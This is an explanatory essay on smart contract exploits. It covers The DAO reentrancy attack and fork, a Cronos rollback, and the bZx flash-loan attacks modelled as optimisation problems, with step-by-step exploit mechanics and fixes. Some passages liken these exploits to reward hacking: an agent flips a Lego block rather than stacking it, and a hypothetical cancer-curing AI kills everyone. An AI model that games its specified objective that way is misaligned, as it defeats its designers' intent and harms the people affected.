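# Smart contract exploits: what happens when incentives are written in code and attackers optimise against them

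## What is a smart contract, and in what sense does its code set an incentive?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money or other assets and moves them according to its code. Nick Szabo coined the term and set out the idea in 1994. He also made the usual comparison with a vending machine, which delivers a snack when someone inserts the right coins and presses the right button, without a shop assistant having to agree to the sale. The idea became practical at scale when Ethereum, a public network for running such programs, went live in July 2015. Within five years programmers had used it to build exchanges, lenders and trading platforms with no company in the middle, a field called decentralised finance, or DeFi. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) put the money in DeFi contracts at over 8 billion dollars.

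A smart contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, even in a way its authors never thought of. Since 2016, attackers have searched contract code for such payments and collected them. An exploit here means a sequence of valid transactions that extracts value the authors did not intend the contract to pay. Researchers who train AI systems have a related problem, because they also write an objective as code and run a search procedure on it, and the procedure sometimes scores highly in ways nobody wanted. The damage is easier to count with contracts because it is recorded on a public ledger in units of money.

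### A ledger that runs programs

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. New entries, called transactions, arrive in batches called blocks, about every twelve seconds on Ethereum. Every computer with a full copy, called a node, checks them against the same rules. Bitcoin's rules mostly concern payments. For example, an address cannot spend more bitcoin than it has received. Ethereum's rules also cover programs, called smart contracts, so *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, a page in its developer documentation, describes a machine that moves from state to state. The state S consists of every account, every balance and all the data stored by contracts at one moment. A set of valid transactions T turns it into a new state S′, which the documentation writes as Y(S, T) = S′.

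The function is deterministic, which means that the same S and T always give the same S′. Otherwise, nodes could disagree about what the ledger contains. Collins's *Oracles* gives the example of one node that runs a contract and gets 3 while another gets 7.

Two types of account can hold assets on Ethereum. A person controls a user account through a private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, and anyone who has the key controls the account's assets. A contract account has no key, and its code alone determines what leaves it. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a contract runs only when a transaction from a user account reaches it, either directly or through another contract. Ethereum's own currency is ether (ETH). Nearly every other asset on the network is a token, which is a contract that keeps a table of who owns how many units. Transferring ten units subtracts ten from the sender's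 row and adds ten to the recipient's.

Programmers mostly write contracts in a language named Solidity. A compiler turns the Solidity into instructions for the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), the common environment in which every node runs them. The developers' *Introduction to smart contracts* contains a vending machine written in some two dozen lines of Solidity. It starts with a stock of 100 cupcakes. A buyer calls the `purchase` function with the number of cupcakes they want and some ether, and two `require` lines check that the buyer sent at least 1 ETH per cupcake and that enough cupcakes remain. If either check fails, the call stops and nothing changes. If both pass, the contract subtracts the cupcakes from its own balance and adds them to the buyer's. A second function, `refill`, raises the stock, and a `require` line lets only the owner call it.

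The code differs from what a shopkeeper would want in two ways. The first test in `purchase` requires a payment of at least the price, so a buyer who sends 5 ETH for one cupcake gets one cupcake and no change. No function pays ether out, so the owner can restock the machine but never collect the takings. This doesn't matter in a teaching example meant to show the syntax, but nodes on the live network would run the code exactly as written.

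Transactions are atomic, meaning they either take effect as a whole or leave the contracts' records unchanged. If a condition fails partway through, the EVM restores the earlier state, even when the transaction has passed through several contracts by different authors. This lets lenders offer flash loans, which need no collateral because the borrower must repay within the same transaction.

Running code costs money. Each operation uses a set amount of gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, and the sender pays a price per unit. In the worked example in *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer of ether uses 21,000 gas at 12 gwei (billionths of an ether) each, or 0.000252 ETH. The sender also sets a gas limit. If a transaction hits the limit, it stops and the EVM undoes its changes, but the sender still pays for the gas. Without this limit, a single endless loop could jam the network. A failed attempt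 at anything therefore costs its gas fee. Qin and colleagues found flash loan transactions that used over 4 million gas, which would cost about 0.048 ETH to try at 12 gwei.

Every node stores the code of every contract, so anyone can read it, at least in compiled form. Anyone can also call a contract, and programmers can write contracts that call other people's without asking permission. Developers refer to this as composability and generally regard it as the system's main attraction. They cannot edit a contract once it is on the chain, even to fix a flaw they find the day after release.

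*Upgrading smart contracts* describes a way around this called the proxy pattern. Users deal with a small fixed contract that holds the balances and passes every call to a second contract containing the rules. To change the rules, the owner points the first contract at a new second one. This lets the owner repair flaws, but users must trust the owner not to change the rules against them. Some projects add a timelock, a compulsory delay before any change takes effect, which gives unhappy users time to withdraw but also gives attackers time to exploit a flaw before it is repaired.

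### Exchanges, lenders and the prices they read

A few kinds of service are involved in most exploits. The first is the automated market maker, an exchange with no order book or human dealer. It is a contract that holds a pool of two tokens and trades them with anyone at a price set by a formula. Under the simplest formula, the constant-product rule, a trade can change the amounts x and y of the two tokens in the pool but must keep the product x × y the same.

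Take the example that Qin and colleagues use, a pool with 10 ETH and 10 WBTC (a token that stands for bitcoin), and ignore fees. The product is 100. A trader pays in 10 ETH, so the pool now has 20 ETH, and to keep the product at 100 it must have 5 WBTC. The trader receives the other 5. In general a trader who pays in a receives b, where

(x + a)(y − b) = xy, and so b = ya / (x + a).

For a very small trade this comes to a price of x / y, which is the pool's quoted price. It was 1 ETH per WBTC before the trade. The trader paid 10 ETH for 5 WBTC, an average of 2. Afterwards the quote is 20 / 5 = 4. A second trader with another 10 ETH does much worse:

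| | ETH in pool | WBTC in pool | Quoted price (ETH per WBTC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| After 10 ETH buys 5 WBTC | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| After a further 10 ETH buys 1.67 WBTC | 30 | 3.33 | 9 |

The average price of a trade is always the geometric mean of the quotes before and after it (here √(1 × 4) = 2). Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expected and the price they got, which was 100% for the first trader. A trade of a given size moves the quote less in a larger pool. On 15 February 2020 the pool for this pair on Uniswap, a large exchange of this type, held about 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC, and a 10 ETH purchase would have shifted the quote by roughly 0.7%.

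The contract has no data on WBTC's price elsewhere. If other exchanges still sell WBTC for 1 ETH while this pool quotes 4, anyone can buy it there, sell it here and keep the difference, and their selling pushes the pool's quote back down. The designers rely on this profit motive to keep the price right, and it mostly works. But the first trader could also sell the 5 WBTC straight back and recover the 10 ETH, minus fees. Anyone with enough money can therefore push the quote to 4 and back again, paying only the fees.

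The second service is lending. A lender on a blockchain cannot take a defaulter to court, and often does not know who the borrower is, so it asks for collateral worth more than the loan. In 2020 the usual requirement was 125% to 150% of the loan's value, according to Qin and colleagues. At 150%, a borrower who deposits ether worth 1,500 dollars can borrow at most 1,000 dollars' worth of another token. People accept these terms to get cash without selling their ether, or to bet on its price.

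Suppose ether then falls by 10%. The collateral is now worth 1,350 dollars, which is below the requirement, so an outsider can liquidate the loan by repaying some or all of the debt and receiving collateral worth somewhat more than the repayment. The developers include this bonus because a contract cannot act until someone calls it. If nobody had a reason to send the transaction, the code would do nothing as the collateral lost value. As with the exchange, the developers have written a payment to strangers into the rules, and they want strangers to claim it.

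The borrower's incentive to repay depends on the price that the contract uses. Let p be the true price of a unit of collateral, q the price in the contract, and c the required collateral ratio. The borrower can take out q / c for each unit. If q / c is greater than p, the borrower profits by borrowing the maximum and never repaying. At a required ratio of 150%, that happens when the contract's price is more than 1.5 times the true price. For example, if the contract values ETH at 200 dollars when its true price is 100, a borrower with 15 ETH can borrow 2,000 dollars, abandon collateral worth 1,500 and keep the 500 difference.

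A contract's price oracle is the source from which it reads a price. Contracts cannot look anything up outside the blockchain, because different nodes might get different answers at different moments, so somebody has to put the price on the ledger first. Outside reporters can send prices in by transaction. Maker, an early lender, takes the median of the prices its reporters submit, so one bad report does little harm. A contract can also read the price quoted by an exchange that is already on the chain, which requires no trust in any reporter. If a lender had used the small pool above as its oracle, a single trade of 10 ETH would have raised the WBTC price it read from 1 ETH to 4 ETH.

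### Payoffs, rewards and the search for the best sequence

Nothing in the vending machine, the exchange or the lender is an incentive in the sense of a line that reads "reward". The code contains tests and transfers. The incentive comes from putting them together. Fix a state s, let a person P send the transactions a₁, …, aₙ, and let s′ be the state that results. Write b(s, P) for P's balance in s. Then

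payoff to P = b(s′, P) − b(s, P).

*Unity is Strength* (2021), a paper about value that traders can extract across several blockchains, uses essentially this definition. For a given state, the contracts' code assigns a payoff to every sequence of transactions, including those the contracts' authors never anticipated. *Clockwork Finance* (2021) defines extractable value as the most that a given player could gain, in the network's main token, through any valid sequence of blocks of a given length. It uses blocks because whoever assembles a block can reorder or leave out other people's transactions and insert new ones, and so has more options than an ordinary user.

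Anyone may search for the best sequence. Because the code and the state are public and the transition function is deterministic, a searcher can work out a sequence's payoff before sending it. For research, Qin and colleagues made a private copy of Ethereum as it stood one block before an attack in February 2020, and ran their improved version of the attack on the copy.

The main uncertainty is that other people's transactions may execute first and change s. How much this matters depends on whether the whole plan fits into one atomic transaction. *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, classes an exploit as "technical" if an attacker can carry it out atomically. An "economic" exploit needs several actions at different times, so the attacker has to put money down in advance and may misjudge how the market will respond.

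A reinforcement learning agent is in a similar position to the searcher. It is a program that learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a number that code computes from what happens in the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. Others call this reward hacking. In one example, a simulated task with Lego bricks, the designers wanted the agent to put a red block on top of a blue one. Their code rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. The agent turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it, which raised the bottom face to the height of the block.

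Krakovna and colleagues also work out that the reward should have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block's top. Each condition is obvious once an agent has flipped the block, just as a missing `require` line in a contract is obvious once someone has exploited its absence. Unlike reward code, though, a contract has no line that computes the payoff, and the payoff can change when a stranger deploys another contract that trades with the first.

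### What counts as an exploit

In many of the largest cryptocurrency thefts, someone steals a private key or tricks the owner into signing a transaction that empties the account. The trick works partly because raw transaction data is hard to read. The non-technical *Introduction to smart contracts* on Ethereum's website warns users about "blind signing", which means approving a transaction without understanding what it will do. Neither kind of theft is an exploit in the sense used here. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) makes the distinction clear by limiting each adversary to the transactions they can craft from their own private knowledge. Stealing a key enlarges that set of transactions, whereas an exploiter finds a better sequence within it, without using anyone else's secrets.

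If the cupcake machine's author had left out the owner check in `refill`, anyone could have created cupcakes at will, and that would be an exploit. If a thief copied the owner's key and then called `refill`, that would not be an exploit, because the contract would have done what its author meant it to do for the holder of that key.

A large payoff does not make a transaction an exploit either. The same 2026 paper gives the example of an airdrop, a contract that gives tokens away, from which any user can withdraw the entire balance. The formula above does not distinguish this from a raid. Liquidators and arbitrageurs also profit, and the designers rely on them. The paper's own measure is the loss that an adversary can inflict on a chosen set of contracts, which can differ widely from the adversary's gain. In the attack of 15 February 2020 that Qin and colleagues reconstruct, the lender lost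 about 2,331 ETH and the attacker cleared 1,194. But measuring loss does not identify exploits either, because an airdrop is supposed to lose its whole balance. Neither the state nor the code records what the contract's authors and users wanted it to do. Whether taking an unintended payment is theft depends on the gap between that intent and the code, which the formulas do not measure.

Qin and colleagues tentatively offer two signs that a flash loan is malicious. The attacker profits from a distorted state they created within the transaction, such as a price they have just pushed up, and the profit comes from other participants' losses. These signs are sensible for flash loans but don't work for exploits in general. Many ordinary trades show the second sign, since one side's gain is often the other's loss. Exploiting a missing owner test doesn't show the first, because the person who calls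 `refill` has distorted nothing.

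## What happened to The DAO, and who decided that it was theft?

In June 2016, less than a year after the network went live, Ethereum's users had their first large dispute over what a contract's authors had meant. The contract was The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund with no managers. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code. From 30 April anyone could send the contract ether and receive tokens, and token holders would vote on which ventures to finance. By the end of May the contract held about 11.5 million ETH, around 15% of all ether, worth about 150 million dollars. On 17 June an anonymous attacker moved about 3.6 million ETH out of it, just under a third, by using the procedure for investors who wanted to leave.

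### The way out of the fund

Token holders could not withdraw their ether directly. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) describes a process called splitting, which took 34 days. A holder who wanted to leave first proposed a new curator, usually themselves. (Curators approved the addresses that the fund could pay.) After seven days the holder could call a function, `splitDAO`, which moved their share of the ether into a new contract with the same code, a "child DAO". After the child's 27-day start-up period, the holder could propose to pay its whole balance to themselves, vote yes and collect the ether.

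`splitDAO` did four things in this order:

1. It computed the caller's share, which was the caller's tokens times the fund's ether, divided by the total number of tokens. It read both totals from a record that the contract had saved for that split, so they stayed the same however often the function ran.
2. It sent the share to the child DAO.
3. It called another function, `withdrawRewardFor`, to pay the caller a portion of any profits the fund had made.
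4. It subtracted the caller's tokens from the total and set the caller's balance to zero.

### How the attacker collected one share many times

The flaw was in step 3. When a contract receives a payment on Ethereum, the payment can also run that contract's code, and the sender's code waits until it finishes. Phil Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016) describes how the attacker made the split through a contract whose code responded to any payment by calling `splitDAO` again. The first call had not yet reached step 4, so the attacker's balance was still intact, and `splitDAO` computed the same share and sent it to the child DAO a second time. Programmers use the term reentrancy for calling a contract again before an earlier call has finished updating its records.

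Suppose the fund holds 100 ETH against 100 tokens, and the attacker owns 10 tokens. The attacker's contract enters `splitDAO` three times before letting the calls finish:

| | ETH in the fund | ETH in the attacker's child DAO | Attacker's recorded tokens | All tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the split | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| First call reaches step 3 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Second call reaches step 3 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
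| Third call reaches step 3 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| All three calls finish | 70 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

An honest split would have left 90 ETH for the other 90 tokens, but here 70 ETH remains for them. An honest split also passes through the state in the second row, where the fund has paid out 10 ETH but its records still show the tokens. This does no harm unless someone else's code runs at that moment, and step 3 ran the caller's code then.

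The profit payment was only 0.00000002 ETH per call because the fund had not financed anything yet. But `withdrawRewardFor` made the payment however small it was, even zero, and the attacker needed it only to hand over control. The large sums left the fund in step 2.

Ethereum limited how deeply calls could nest, so a single transaction could collect the share only about thirty times before step 4 wiped out the attacker's tokens. To keep them, the attacking contract transferred its tokens to a second contract in the deepest call. The waiting calls then set an already empty balance to zero, and the second contract could use the tokens for another round. In the example, the attacker would still have 10 tokens after taking 30 ETH, and could take another 30.

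The repair is to change the order:

| | Order in The DAO | Corrected order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Compute the amount owed | Compute the amount owed |
| Second | Pay it, which runs the recipient's code | Set the recipient's balance to zero |
| Third | Set the recipient's balance to zero | Pay it, which runs the recipient's code |

With the corrected order, a second entry computes a share of 0 × 100 / 100 = 0. *Known Attacks*, in Ethereum Contract Security Techniques and Tips, gives a withdrawal function in this form, with the payment inside a `require` line so that a failed payment leaves the balance intact. Fixing `splitDAO` would have taken slightly more care. `withdrawRewardFor` used the token balance to work out the profit share, so simply moving step 4 up would have cost departing investors their profits. The function had to compute both amounts, then update the records, then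 pay.

News reports valued the theft at anywhere from 40 million to 150 million dollars. Emin Gün Sirer's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, written for Hacking Distributed on the day of the hack, gives an early count of more than 2 million ETH, or 40 million dollars. *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) puts it at more than 60 million, about a third of the fund. *Incident 50* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms that people attribute to AI, gives 3.7 million ETH and 70 million dollars. Figures of 150 million refer to the whole fund. Most of the remaining spread comes from the price of ether, which fell from 21.50 to 15 dollars within hours of the news. 3.6 million ETH was worth 77 million dollars at the higher price and 54 million at the lower.

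### What people knew beforehand

Three weeks before the attack, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had asked the curators to stop approving proposals until someone repaired the fund's rules. The problems they described came from the fund's incentives and did not involve reentrancy. Investors who voted on a proposal could neither split nor sell their tokens until voting closed, so those who thought a proposal was bad did better to leave at once than to vote no and risk having to help pay for it. A large investor could exploit the missing no votes by adding a block of yes votes at the last minute. The three also described a "stalking" attack, in which somebody follows a departing investor into the child DAO, buys 53% of it and blocks the payout until the victim pays a ransom.

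They also pointed out that an attacker's gains may lie outside the contract. Someone who had bet on a fall in ether's price could profit from damaging The DAO even if the attack itself lost money. After 17 June, people spread rumours of such a bet without evidence. The formula for the payoff from a sequence of transactions leaves out such gains.

According to Hacking Distributed, an audit of the EVM by the security firm Least Authority had identified the reentrancy problem. On 9 June the entrepreneur Peter Vessenes published a post about it, calling it "Race-To-Empty". BokkyPooBah, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Ethereum Stack Exchange, reproduced his example, a withdrawal function that pays out before setting the balance to zero. On 12 June Stephan Tual of Slock.it told investors that their money was safe. The attacker must already have filed the split proposal by then, because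 it needed seven days to mature.

By this time, The DAO's developers had written a fix, which was waiting for the token holders' approval. It made `withdrawRewardFor` record the profit payment before making it, so a second call would find nothing more due. The fix would not have stopped the attack, because the function would still have made a payment of zero, which would have run the recipient's code and allowed it to call `splitDAO`. The repaired function and `splitDAO` were each sound alone but unsafe together. Even the designer of Solidity had reviewed The DAO's code before the sale.

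### Buterin's definition of theft

Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) announced the attack on 17 June in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* and explained that the ether was stuck in a child DAO for the time being. Two days later, Buterin (2016), in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security*, listed the major bugs on Ethereum so far, which besides The DAO included smaller thefts and losses of 100 to 10,000 ETH in games and token contracts. He argued that all of them came down to a difference between implementation and intent, and he defined theft or loss as this difference. If the code and the intent were the same, a "theft" would be a donation and a "loss" would be someone choosing to burn their own money.

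He then asked why programmers don't just write their intent down in full. His answer drew on friendly-AI research, an older name for work on making very capable AI systems act as people want. Researchers in that field use "complexity of value" for the claim that human values are too many and too intricate to state completely, so any attempt leaves out some corner cases. A powerful optimiser would search for those cases. In Buterin's example, an AI told to cure cancer gets most of the way with molecular biology, then eliminates the remaining cancer by killing everyone, or by freezing people if the order forbids killing.

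A rule against stealing 10,000 ETH from a DAO has to allow for a payment that the DAO approved in return for a useful service. Whoever writes the rule then has to decide what counts as manipulating the approval, and whether anyone did so. Even a contract that lets any stranger become its owner might be a game whose players agreed to that. Buterin concluded that nobody can prove "fairness" as a theorem, because a long enough list of fairness claims might itself contain a bug.

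Buterin's argument fits some of his cases much better than others. The attacker broke a rule that is easy to state: an investor who leaves takes out one share per token, once. A programmer could write it as an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state, by requiring the fund to have a full share of ether for every remaining token whenever outside code can run. The developers intended this rule but failed to implement it. The voting rules fit his argument better, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a fund should let an investor vote against a proposal and then leave before paying for it. Buterin lists The DAO under both reentrancy and "subtle game-theoretic weaknesses" that people might not even agree are bugs.

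He expected several partial measures to help, including standard components, compiler warnings, proofs of particular properties and waiting periods. The DAO was his example of a waiting period that worked, since the lock on the child DAO greatly limited the harm. He was wary of banning reentrancy because he expected a ban to create new surprises for programmers. He noted that a general exchange has to call token contracts written by strangers, and suggested a lock that keeps other callers out until such a call returns.

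### The case for "code is law"

The rival view, known by the slogan "code is law", is that a transaction is legitimate if the contract accepts it, whatever anyone intended. According to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*, The DAO was supposed to operate on this philosophy, so its investors can hardly claim to have been surprised by it.

Sirer, who had criticised the fund but did not want to see it robbed, made the best-known argument against calling the attack a hack within hours of it. He wrote on Hacking Distributed that calling something a hack requires a specification of the right behaviour, and The DAO had none apart from its code, which the attacker had understood better than its developers. He also thought the developers would have been happy to keep the attacker's money if the attacker had lost it by mistake, which would mean treating the code as binding only when it favoured the fund.

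Intervention also harms everyone who relies on other contracts. Buterin's essay explains that smart contracts are useful because users can rely on them without knowing or trusting the people behind them. If the network's leading developers can undo an outcome, users have to trust them. Ethereum did not rewrite its ledger for the smaller thefts on his list, so the protection would go to projects too big to ignore. The people deciding were not neutral either, since BitMEX lists Buterin and several other prominent Ethereum developers among The DAO's curators.

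Sirer's point about the specification is weaker than it looks. On 26 May, he and his two co-authors had published a description of splitting in which a departing investor transfers their own holdings to a new contract, and nobody disputed it. The code is also evidence of this intent, because `splitDAO` ends by setting the investor's balance to zero, which has no purpose unless each token entitles its owner to one payment. So it is reasonable to say that the attacker took money that nobody meant the contract to pay. Someone can accept that this was theft and still object to changing the ledger, because they think no group should have the power to reverse it.

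### Two ledgers

The attacker could not spend the ether for several weeks, which gave others time to act. On 21 June, a group of volunteers, including people from Slock.it and the Ethereum Foundation, began draining the rest of the fund so that nobody else could. They used the same bug, and by BitMEX's estimate they secured around 70% of the money. The code allowed both sets of withdrawals, and people called one a rescue and the other a theft only because of what they believed each side planned to do with the money. A post on Hacking Distributed (2016) describes how the attacker had meanwhile bought into other investors' splits to attack them as well, much as the May paper had warned.

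The developers first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that would make miners (the operators who then assembled Ethereum's blocks) refuse any transaction that moved the attacker's ether. Péter Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the community to choose, and acknowledged that some people doubted there was a problem to fix. On 28 June Felix Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, reported a flaw in the soft fork's code that let anyone slow the network down by running computations up to the block's gas limit without paying. The developers dropped the plan.

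That left a hard fork, a change that computers running the old software would reject. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced that an online poll of ether holders would set the default option in Geth, the most widely used node software. Holders of only 5.5% of all ether took part. The vote was 87% in favour, and a single address cast a quarter of the votes in favour. Peter Todd had earlier complained of pressure on opponents in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, which quoted a message in which Slock.it asked for the identity of anyone organising against a fork.

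On 20 July, at block 1,920,000, nodes running the new software moved The DAO's ether into a contract from which token holders could withdraw it. They did this without a transaction, because the programmers had written a one-off exception into the function that turns one state of the ledger into the next. The exception did not change anyone else's transactions. By November 2017 investors had claimed 97.3% of the ether.

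Some operators kept running the old rules, and their version of the ledger became Ethereum Classic, with its own currency, ETC. Both ledgers have the same history up to the fork, so anyone who owned ether before it now owned coins on both. The attacker kept about 3.6 million ETC, worth roughly 60 million dollars in November 2017 by BitMEX's estimate, and gave 1,000 of them to a fund for Ethereum Classic's developers. The volunteers also held about 8 million ETC that was clearly meant for the investors. In August they tried without notice to exchange about 3 million of it for other currencies, but the exchanges froze most of it, and the volunteers then agreed to return the coins to the investors. No court had ruled on any of this. The node operators decided it by choosing which software to run, and they split into two groups that made opposite decisions and whose ledgers both still exist.

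### The Cronos rollback

Ten years later, the operators of another blockchain made a similar decision in less than half a day. Tectonic is a lender on Cronos, a network associated with the exchange Crypto.com. On 30 August 2026, an attacker drove up the price of Tectonic's thinly traded token and used it as collateral to borrow $120.4 million of other assets, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Tectonic's code ran as written, but on a false price. The researcher Weilin Li compared the attack to an earlier one on Mango Markets, another lender. The Cronos team noticed after about 36 minutes. The network's validators, the operators who approve blocks, stopped it and restarted it from the last block before the attack.

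This discarded 10,961 blocks, or 114 minutes of history. The restart undid about 111.2 million dollars of the borrowing, but 9.19 million had already moved to other networks. It also undid every unrelated transaction from that period, so a shopkeeper who had accepted a payment then lost it. Cronos called the decision hard, but defended it by saying that a restart without the rollback would have left the assets with the attacker.

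Ethereum's developers could limit their change to a few accounts because the waiting period had kept the stolen ether in place. They had 33 days to argue, and the losing side could carry on with the old ledger. On Cronos, the money was already leaving, so every minute of debate would have increased the losses. Users who objected also had fewer options. Protos' *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* reports that the network has 33 validators, who serve by invitation only, so an objector could not join them and keep the discarded version going. Crypto.com had also sold and advertised Tectonic's token, so, as with the curators of The DAO, people with ties to the failed project had an interest in how the network responded.

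### Whether The DAO is an AI incident

The AI Incident Database lists The DAO as its fiftieth entry, with the summary that The DAO allegedly "developed and deployed an AI system". Its annotators classified the failure as one of "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designers' true intentions, which describes the bug well. Another annotator noted that it was unclear whether any AI was involved. No AI was involved, because the contract was a fixed program that counted votes and moved ether, and a person found the flaw.

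One set of annotations in the AI Incident Database uses criteria from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. According to the database's *CSETv1 Charts* page, an AI harm requires an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event, a direct link from that event to a system's behaviour, and an AI system. The DAO case does not qualify because it involved no AI system, and the same page notes that some entries do not meet the definition. The case may still be worth keeping as an example of a specification failure, but it does not belong in a count of harms caused by AI. A machine-made classification of the DAO entry lists "AI" as the cause and "unintentional" as the intent, so anyone who tallied accidents from those labels would include a theft that a person planned at least a week ahead.

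## How did flash loans turn an attack into an optimisation problem?

The DAO's attacker collected one share per call, and its size depended on how many tokens they had bought beforehand. Other exploits also need money up front. To profit from a lender that takes its prices from an exchange, an attacker first has to trade enough there to move the price, which can take a million dollars. From early 2020, flash loans let anyone borrow that much for the length of one transaction.

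### Why the lender is safe

A flash lender is a contract that holds a pool of tokens supplied by depositors. Within one transaction it does the following:

1. It sends the borrower's contract any amount up to the whole pool.
2. It calls the borrower's contract, which does whatever the borrower programmed it to do.
3. When that call returns, it checks that the pool has its tokens back, plus any fee.

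If the check fails, the EVM undoes the whole transaction, including the transfer in step 1, so the ledger never records an unpaid flash loan. The lender doesn't need collateral or the borrower's identity. Depositors still bear the risk of a bug in the lender's own code.

*Flashot* (Cao, Zou and Cheng, 2021) traces the idea of flash loans to Marble, a start-up that proposed it in July 2018. The lender Aave began advertising flash loans in January 2020, when the trading platform dYdX already allowed them through an undocumented feature. By March, each had more than 20 million dollars to lend, according to Qin and colleagues. Aave charged 0.09%, or 9 ETH on a loan of 10,000 ETH. dYdX charged 1 wei, the smallest unit of ether, which is worth practically nothing.

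People also use these loans in ways that designers want. In November 2020, a bot borrowed about 46 million DAI (a token meant to be worth a dollar) and repaid a failing loan at the lender Compound. It took the collateral it was due as liquidator, returned the borrowed DAI and kept about $3.6 million.

### 15 February 2020: a purchase at three times the market price

bZx was a lender that also offered margin trading. A customer put down a deposit, bZx added money from its lenders' pool, and the contract used the total to buy another token, which it held as security. If the token turned out to be worth less than the loan, the lenders bore the loss. Qin and colleagues reconstruct the attacker's transaction:

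1. Borrow 10,000 ETH from dYdX.
2. Deposit 5,500 ETH at Compound and borrow 112 WBTC against it.
3. Deposit 1,300 ETH at bZx for a bet, with fivefold leverage, that ether would fall against WBTC. bZx added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and spent the total on Uniswap, where 5,638 ETH bought only 51.35 WBTC.
4. Sell the 112 WBTC on Uniswap for 6,871 ETH.
5. Repay the 10,000 ETH.

The Uniswap pool was small for trades of this size:

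| | ETH in pool | WBTC in pool | Quoted price (ETH per WBTC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 2,818 | 77.1 | 36.55 |
| After bZx's purchase | 8,455 | 25.7 | 328.5 |
| After the attacker's sale | 1,584 | 137.7 | 11.50 |

bZx paid an average of 110 ETH per WBTC, three times the market price, and the attacker then sold into the pool that bZx had just filled with ether. Over the next two days the attacker bought 112 WBTC for 4,378 ETH at ordinary prices, repaid Compound and recovered the 5,500 ETH. They abandoned the deposit at bZx. The profit was therefore 6,871 − 4,378 − 1,300, or about 1,194 ETH.

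bZx's lenders had paid 4,338 ETH towards WBTC worth about 2,007, which is the loss of 2,331 ETH. Most of the difference between their loss and the attacker's profit went to arbitrageurs. The attacker's sale had left WBTC in the pool at less than a third of its market price, and Cao and colleagues estimate that traders could make about 1,161 ETH by buying it.

bZx's code should have refused the trade, because the position was worth less than half its loan from the moment it opened. The contract had a check for this, but a bug let the trade skip it, as the security firm PeckShield found. *FlashSyn* (2022), a paper on generating such attacks automatically, also puts the root cause in bZx's own code, in a function named `mintWithEther`. Had the check run, the trade would have failed and the EVM would have undone everything, including the flash loan.

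### 18 February 2020: a loan against a false price

Three days later, someone attacked bZx again, this time through its price oracle. The collateral was sUSD, another token meant to be worth a dollar, issued by the Synthetix project.

1. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH from bZx's own flash loan service.
2. They spent 900 ETH on sUSD, 540 of it through Uniswap and 360 through a reserve on the exchange Kyber. bZx took its price from these two sources. The purchases pushed the quote from 268.30 sUSD per ETH to 106.05 on Uniswap and 108.44 on Kyber.
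3. They spent another 3,518 ETH at Synthetix, which still sold sUSD at the old price, and bought all 943,838 sUSD on offer.
4. They deposited their 1,099,841 sUSD at bZx and borrowed 6,799.27 ETH.
5. They repaid the 7,500 ETH and kept 2,381.41.

At the true price of 268.30, the collateral was worth 4,099 ETH. bZx required 150% collateral, so it would have lent about 2,733 ETH at that price. But the contract priced sUSD at about 2.5 times its true value, far above the 1.5 times at which default becomes profitable. The attacker borrowed 6,799 ETH, so the lenders lost 2,700 ETH. The attacker's only real cost was the 319 ETH lost in step 2, where 900 ETH bought sUSD worth 581 ETH at the true price. That left a profit of about 2,381 ETH.

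Once the price was distorted, every ETH spent at Synthetix bought enough sUSD to borrow about 1.66 ETH at bZx. The flash loan helped most at this stage, because the profit grew in proportion to the money put in until Synthetix had no more sUSD to sell.

### The variables, the constraints and the maximum

To find the largest payoff, Qin and colleagues fix the sequence of steps, which they call the attack vector, and leave the amounts free. They write each step as a function that takes the state before it and an amount p chosen by the attacker, and gives the state after it:

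Sᵢ = Tᵢ(Sᵢ₋₁; pᵢ).

Chaining the functions gives the final state in terms of the starting state and the amounts. The problem is to choose the amounts that maximise the attacker's final balance while satisfying the constraints set by each contract's rules.

In the 15 February attack, the attacker has two amounts to choose: p₁, the ETH deposited at Compound, and p₂, the ETH deposited at bZx. R is the ETH the attacker receives for selling the borrowed WBTC.

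| Constraint | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| p₁ + p₂ ≤ 10,000 | The ETH available for the flash loan at dYdX |
| 0.75 p₁ / 36.48 ≤ 155.70 | Compound lends up to 75% of the collateral's value, at 36.48 ETH per WBTC, and has 155.70 WBTC to lend |
| (5 / 1.153 − 1) p₂ ≤ 4,858.74 | bZx's leverage formula, and the ETH it has to lend |
| R ≥ p₁ + p₂ | The attacker must repay the flash loan |

The constant-product rule determines R. The attacker borrows w = 0.75 p₁ / 36.48 WBTC. Ignoring fees, bZx's purchase leaves the pool with x = 2,817.77 + 5 p₂ / 1.153 ETH and y = 2,817.77 × 77.08 / x WBTC. Then

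R = xw / (y + w), and profit = R − p₂ − 39.08 w,

where 39.08 is the price in ETH at which the attacker later bought WBTC back.

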